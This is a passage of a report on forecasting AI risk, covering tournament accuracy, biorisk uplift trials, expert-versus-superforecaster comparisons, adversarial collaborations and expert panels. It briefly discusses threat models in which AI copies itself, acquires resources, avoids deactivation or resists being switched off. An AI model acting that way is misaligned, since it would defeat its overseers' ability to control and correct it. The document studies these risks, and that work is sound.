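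Skill and risk estimates could be related even though the measured correlation is near zero, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, the expected correlation between scores and estimates would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link in either direction.

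Even a strong link would not show that skill at forecasting next year's benchmarks helps in forecasting extinction. Someone can predict a score on the MATH benchmark by studying earlier scores and the growth in computing power. The chance of extinction also depends on whether people could lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and on how governments and companies would respond to early failures. None of the tournament's resolved questions tested forecasters' judgment on either issue.

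There is some evidence about how forecasting skill holds up over longer periods, but those periods are much shorter than the roughly 28,000 days between the tournament and 2100. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

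Older long-range forecasts provide little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. Open Philanthropy looked at past exercises and found that forecasters rarely quantified their confidence and usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. Most of the forecasts also couldn't be compared with a simple baseline to see how hard the questions had been.

AI forecasters show that a good record on one kind of question doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even a closely related kind with the same deadline. In July 2026, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of ordinary questions, and in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. About a year earlier, though, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.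 According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they did significantly worse on these, apparently because they didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant. People may not share this weakness.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate after two or three years are also accurate after eight, and whether those who are accurate after eight have distinctive views about extinction. That would be better evidence than anything available now, but it would cover only a tenth of the period to 2100.

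### Two surprises about AI and biology

Most questions about AI risk combine a forecaster's view of what AI will be able to do with their view of how much harm it will cause. Two studies of biological risk partly separate these views, and the forecasters' errors went in opposite directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, released in July 2025, summarises a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute then asked for estimates that assumed AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments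 that have gone wrong, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030. Working with the research group SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The institute also thought AI had probably met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

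Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk in 2028 was now about five times their baseline. But when the institute put a similar question to a different panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The second panel may have included people who were less worried or hadn't heard about the test result. The condition may also have misled the first panel, because someone who expects AI to match virologists in the 2030s, and has to imagine it happening by early 2026, will probably picture a much more powerful system than o3.

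The second panel mainly predicted the results of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Its 153 participants had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with very little instruction. All of them had the internet, and half also had language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

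| Share of beginners completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The virologists, who had the most laboratory experience, did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the 5% level.

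The trial's result is also imprecise, because the percentages correspond to only five successes among 76 people and four among 77. The true success rate with language models could be as high as about 13%. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was within the margin of error, but the forecast of 27% with language models was clearly too high.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately went from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their lower figures are weak evidence for a lower risk, because the middle half of all the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

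Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. In the dispute over extinction, someone who thinks AI is dangerous because its test scores keep rising has to explain why those scores didn't turn into practical help in this trial. A sceptic has to allow for the trial's date, since models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only a slow change, with a median success rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters' underestimates of AI on benchmarks are a reason not to rely on those figures.

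### Whose forecasts to prefer

The argument for relying on domain experts is that they know how things work. A forecaster who understands why language models improve as developers add data and computing power can predict abilities that past trends don't show. The four AI questions support this argument, but the hydrogen, carbon capture and laboratory questions count against it. Experts may understand a mechanism better but be too optimistic about how soon it will have an effect, and many have careers that depend on the technology being important.

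Superforecasters usually have no such stake in a field. They are practiced at turning vague beliefs into numbers, and they start from base rates. These habits should help most where change is slow, which may be why they came closer on green technology. The same habits probably hurt them on AI, because few past technologies had improved as fast.

There is little evidence for the popular belief that superforecasters generally beat experts. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed every comparison they could find and were surprised at how few there were. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other names are forum handles.) The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about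 3% better.

The common claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30% comes from a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best formula for pooling forecasts. The formula drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as several dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and moved the pooled probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Much of the 30% may therefore be due to the formula. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialities, in which case the study didn't test domain experts.

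technicalities and colleagues suspected that expertise, some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly would be enough to match the best forecasters, though they gave this only a 33% chance of being right. The tournament's experts roughly fit that description, since they had volunteered to spend months making forecasts. Their parity with superforecasters doesn't show that an expert who has never made a numerical forecast would do as well.

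Commenting on the review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said the best results come from using both groups together. Taking medians improved the 2025 scores, which fits his view, since pooling helps when people make different mistakes. But pooling could not have corrected the errors on AI, because both groups' forecasts were too low and any average of them would also have been too low.

Pooling is also less helpful when the two groups are far apart. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. An equally weighted geometric mean would be about 1%, but the result depends on the weights, and an organiser could get any figure between the two medians by inviting more of one group. On short-run questions, an organiser can choose the weights that would have worked best in the past. The near-zero correlations mean that nobody has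 a comparable way to choose them for extinction.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think that governments should disregard such estimates altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability deserves attention only if the forecaster can justify it by counting similar past events, working from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good record on other questions.

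Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and by calculating roughly how much energy it would take to ruin world agriculture. For AI, they have neither a set of similar events nor a theory that links computing power to loss of control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that counting deaths caused by AI wouldn't help much, because there have been too few to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current systems instead of the future ones that people worry about.

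Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record of predicting elections is no guide to how well they can predict an event as different as human extinction, and the resolved questions have since given this argument some support. They also argue that nobody can detect a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

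These totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes affects their scores far more than the difference in their forecasting does. In a tournament everyone can answer the same questions, and these two would then differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. If all the questions were about such events, roughly 1,400 would be enough to tell the two apart under the logarithmic score and 1,000 under the Brier score. A tournament could therefore, in principle, detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. But detecting one who never goes below 0.01% would take about a hundred times as many questions, all on events rarer than that. No organiser has that many, and they would be about something other than AI.

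Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily, they expect an unsure forecaster to report the high end of her range. They add in a footnote that, more precisely, proper scores reward her for reporting the mean of her range, when the median might be closer to what she believes. If she is 90% sure the risk is 0.01% and 10% sure it is 10%, her best report is about 1%, a hundred times the figure she thinks more likely. But 1% is the probability that follows from her beliefs, so reporting it isn't a bias. Reporting 0.01% would ignore the one-in-ten chance that the danger is serious.

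Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' estimates if they had to pick, because they think trained generalists usually predict better than domain experts. But the tournament's two groups have since proved equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were less accurate on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts about AI milestones, though these have often been wrong too. People discovered those errors within a few years and can learn from them, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor value in such forecasts.

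Forecasters reply that governments have to judge these risks whether or not anyone gives them a number. An official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, and readers will interpret that word very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor make an estimate too when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if no method can estimate the risk. The same reader accepted their advice to favour policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought that policies should also do good if the risk is high.

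They answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that the burden of proof is unequal. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, so those who want restrictions have to defend their high estimates, while others needn't defend low ones. This principle concerns legitimate government and doesn't depend on how well forecasts perform. It is strongest against a burdensome measure, such as a ban on releasing models openly, and much weaker against a mild one, because even a small and poorly supported probability of mass death may justify a modest burden.

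Another reader argued that even better forecasts of extinction risk from AI wouldn't show officials what a particular policy would change. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, so it shows officials what happens if they do nothing. AI risk exists only because people build AI, and the companies that build it also work on controlling it because customers want products that do as they are told. A forecast of a 3% chance of extinction already includes the forecaster's guesses about all that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, makes a similar point and recommends asking conditional questions about specific choices. It also recommends using forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, not as precise figures to plan around.

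The biological risk study had already asked questions of this kind. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Even if both figures are several times too high, the experts could be roughly right that these measures remove about two thirds of the risk. That estimate has no track record either, but an official can compare it with the cost of screening. The case for screening also doesn't depend on which of the two groups is right about extinction.

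## Bringing sceptics and worried experts together: the 2023 AI risk collaboration

The scores on resolved questions didn't show whose estimate of extinction to trust. In 2023, two years before it published those scores, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what they could learn by 2030 that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither side moved far in two months. They expect that answering one of the best questions the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

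### Two groups chosen to disagree

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator, to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute chose 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament: nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All 11 had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants.

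For the "concerned" group, the institute looked for 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Several members of the group had good public forecasting records.

The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, and the institute paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online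 forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's and excludes a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people.

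Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour.

### What two months of argument changed

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
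|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Nearly all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But the debate may not have caused much of it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said governments or the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

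Full conversions are unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars in such projects can often run an experiment together, but the participants in the AI project could only name evidence that might arrive later.

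### Wider harms and longer periods

A participant suggested asking about other bad outcomes and later dates, and the two groups' answers to these questions were closer. The survey defined severe harm as AI causing extinction, halving the world's population or reducing average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
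| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one severe harm from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one severe harm from AI by 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because the medians come from different people.)

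How closely the two groups agree depends on the question and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe is about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. For any severe harm by 2100, their median is less than five times as high, but the gap widens to 27 points. When the deadline moves to 3023, their median is a third higher and the gap narrows to 10 points.

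The groups also had different harms in mind. The concerned group's medians for three routes to extinction by 2100 (AI causing it intentionally, AI causing it unintentionally, and human misuse) add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The sceptics were mostly worried about disasters that people would survive. Their medians for the same routes add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%.

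Some of the sceptics disliked the label because they thought a 1% risk was high. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. If that is right, at least some policy choices don't depend on settling the dispute.

### Measuring how much an answer would matter

To compare cruxes, the institute needed a measure of how far each answer would move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at p and gives a crux a chance c of a positive answer. Her forecast would become p₁ after a positive answer and p₀ after a negative one. If her beliefs are consistent,

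p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀.

Her expected change, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, is therefore always zero. Someone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. The institute used this equation to work out p₀ from the other three numbers, which participants had given directly.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a positive answer. A positive answer would raise her estimate to 25%, and a negative answer would lower it to 6.25%. Her average estimate afterwards is still 10%, because 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 10%. But the expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 6 percentage points, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 6.

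Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic version, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. Their value of information is the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score from learning the answer. If the answer moves her from p to r, and r is right, the expected improvement is

D(r, p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

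and the value of information is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p).

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.092 + 0.8 × 0.009, or about 0.026 nats. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.325 nats to her. The crux is therefore worth about 8% of that, a figure the institute calls the percentage of the maximum.

A crux about a terrible event has no value of information if the outcome wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code for the project, gives the example of a participant who put the risk from AI at 3%. She saw a 15% chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people by 2030, but her estimate of the risk from AI would stay at 3% whether or not it happened.

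Low estimates also limit how much forecasters can expect their views to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because their current estimate should equal the average of their possible future estimates, and a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average.

### The strongest cruxes

For the typical participant, even the most informative question had little value compared with the oracle. The median value of each person's best crux was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

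For each group as a whole, the best crux that resolves by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the participant's own forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. The sceptics' best crux was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. They thought this unlikely, but if it happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1%.

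Participants may have assumed that people they trusted would change their views only if important new evidence appeared. That is reasonable, but these cruxes are less useful to anyone else because they don't specify what that evidence would be.

The concerned participants' other top cruxes included a theoretical solution to alignment and war between major powers, while the sceptics' included technologies capable of killing everyone and AI interfering in an election. Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

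The institute also measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap between one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 such pairs, the best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would report by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

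Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, under the false names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Existential catastrophe if METR reports it | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Existential catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap is now 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30.3 if METR reported the finding and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. The two people's probabilities that METR will report it, pooled by the geometric mean of odds, give 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, disagreement falls by 5.35%.

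Even this small improvement depends on whose estimate of the crux's probability is right. If the finding has a 31.5% chance, as Yael believes, the possible rise and fall in Yael's forecast cancel out on average, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap is expected to narrow only because the pooled probability is lower than Yael's, so the narrowing comes mainly from Yael becoming less worried if the finding doesn't occur.

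Some answers would probably push the groups further apart. For example, both sides think the alignment researchers probably won't change their minds. If they don't, the concerned participants will become more worried and most sceptics will ignore the result.

Participants also disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would imply about risk. The median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk and four saw no effect. Growth could mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous or that people had learned to control powerful AI, so agreeing on how likely it was would leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

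Nearly all of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030. A positive answer could come at any time, but most negative answers can't be final for at least another three years. The METR question may also be hard to settle, because avoiding deactivation could mean having spare copies that start up when one is shut down, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. All the forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and participants would probably give many of these events different probabilities today.

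### Why the two sides still disagreed

Readers of the 2022 results had suggested that the participants hadn't engaged enough, or that the tournament lacked experts who could make the case for worry. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the collaboration moderate evidence against both explanations. The sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it and could question specialists directly, yet their median forecast hardly changed. At the end, each group could also list most of the other side's best arguments.

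One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out an important argument, the first on that group's own list. It was the argument Soares had made against Carlsmith, that survival needs many things to go right. The sceptics' understanding was therefore good but perhaps not complete, and the organisers' test of it was fairly lenient. A stricter test would have had each side write in the other's voice and asked judges to identify the imitations.

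The project had only two sceptical domain experts and no group of concerned superforecasters, so it couldn't separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of being good at forecasting. Some sceptics admitted that technical questions, such as the future price of computing power, were outside their field.

The groups mostly did not expect to agree much more once the 2030 questions resolved, which suggests that their main disagreement was not about the next few years. However, the organisers asked about one crux at a time, and several surprises together might move people much further than any single one. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being switched off, a sceptic might imagine a harmless technicality, while a worried expert might imagine the AI defying a government.

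Different expectations about the more distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

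They also disagreed about what an advanced AI would try to do. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats, so people could die as a side effect. Sceptics accepted this was possible but saw no evidence it was likely, and pointed out that violence and deception have serious drawbacks even for a very capable system.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of these differences to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

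Readers of the institute's summary questioned this last contrast. One pointed out that it is a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only for AI might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence is against them. A third agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the AI argument to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

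The third reader's point is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that people who have forecast short-run questions well will also forecast this one well. Researchers could resolve the first reader's doubt more easily by asking both groups to judge many-step arguments about subjects unrelated to AI. The institute lists such a study among its ideas for future research.

### Conditional trees

Better questions might reveal stronger cruxes. In a separate project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way of developing such questions from interviews (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

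An interviewee first estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The interviewer then asked for an event by an early date, such as 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change this estimate considerably. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named another by a later date, such as 2050, and then a third, re-estimating the chance of extinction at each point. The result is a conditional tree, a simple diagram of how each event changes the chance of later events and of extinction. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, the events don't all have to occur for extinction to happen. Each event only has to be informative about extinction, even if it wouldn't cause it.

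The team promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions. It then turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions. One is whether AI systems will take basic powers away from large numbers of people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters judged how the answers would affect their own estimates of extinction risk. Nine of the 13 new questions had a higher value of information than any of the platform questions.

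| Questions with the highest value of information | Source | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI takes basic powers away from many people, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Success of an effort to align superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
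| An AI passes a version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that resolve later, the new ones were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The new questions unsurprisingly beat the platforms' questions, which weren't chosen for what they imply about extinction. A harder test would be to compare them with questions from similar experts who were asked for informative questions but didn't use trees. That would show whether the trees helped or whether telling experts the purpose of the questions was enough. The eight judges were relatively sceptical about AI risk and spent no more than a minute on many of their forecasts. The experts in the study were more interested than the superforecasters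 in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI, so they might have ranked the questions differently.

A question can have a high value of information and still be a poor early warning. The question that scored highest would be answered "yes" only after AI had killed many people and the authorities had failed to respond well. A less informative sign that came ten years earlier could be more useful to a government.

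Both projects also rely on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't yet received. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the forecasters when the questions start to resolve in 2030 to see whether their estimates change as they predicted.

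## Two expert panels of 2026 and why their numbers differ

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people about once a month since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In mid-2026 the panel's median expert put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. At about the same time, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey in which experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Different meanings of "catastrophe" could account for most of the gap, but the surveys also differed in nearly everything else.

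### Members, waves and rewards

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) aimed to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed four groups: highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers; leading economists and economists who study AI; staff who had worked on leading AI models or at well-funded AI companies; and researchers at policy institutes. They also let invitees recommend colleagues. Of the 4,013 people on the lists, 280 (7%) took part. Including those who joined by other routes, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

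People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original invitees but 28% of the experts who responded. For staff of the top AI companies, the shares were 18% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers to match the makeup of the original list, and found that the weighting hardly changed the results of the first three waves. Those waves mostly concerned AI's progress and adoption, but affiliation may matter more for forecasts of catastrophe.

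The panel also began with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public get $8 a survey. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, and for the best written reasons. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years, so forecasts for 2050 or 2100 can't be checked against events in time to earn anyone a prize.

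Surveying the same people more than once can distinguish a change in their opinions from a change in who was surveyed. In spring 2026 the panel again answered a first-wave question about how important a technology AI would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average on a ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

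### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about catastrophe, using the 2022 tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The forecasts were conditional, so panelists had to suppose that AI had progressed at a stated speed by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

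If progress is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The scenarios seem to change the risk from AI without changing the other risks much. In the rapid scenario, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about five points for everything else. (Medians don't add or divide exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

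It is less obvious why the slow scenario should be so safe in the long run, since it describes AI only up to 2030. In the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this to happen by 2050. A slow start would delay AGI, but in most cases probably not past 2100. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, so they may expect a decade or two of preparation to remove most of the danger.

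Panelists also expect rapid progress to bring some benefits. The next wave, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

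The text of the institute's Wave 9 summary gives only the experts' medians for the loss of a tenth of humanity. For a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, it gives medians of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters' higher figure is surprising because they gave much lower figures than experts for every AI risk in the 2022 tournament. They may still disagree with experts about larger disasters, since someone can expect AI to cause accidents and still think that people would contain them.

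### From conditional forecasts to an overall risk

Neither 2% nor 10% is the panel's estimate of the risk by 2100. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to weight the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario, including a moderate one between the other two:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe given moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid).

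Suppose the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 28%, 49% and 23%. In 2025, the average expert expected these shares of the panel to choose the three scenarios. The dispute over that question showed that the shares aren't probabilities, so they serve here only as an example. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%, compared with 10% for someone certain of rapid progress.

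Even with proper scenario probabilities, combining the panel's medians or averages could give the wrong answer, because people who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 60% chance and a 20% risk, while another gives it a 10% chance and a 2% risk. Rapid progress adds 12 percentage points to the first panelist's overall risk and 0.2 to the second's, an average of 6.1. Multiplying their average chance (35%) by their average risk (11%) gives only 3.9. The institute could avoid this error by calculating each panelist's overall risk and then taking the median.

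### Does faster progress cause the extra risk?

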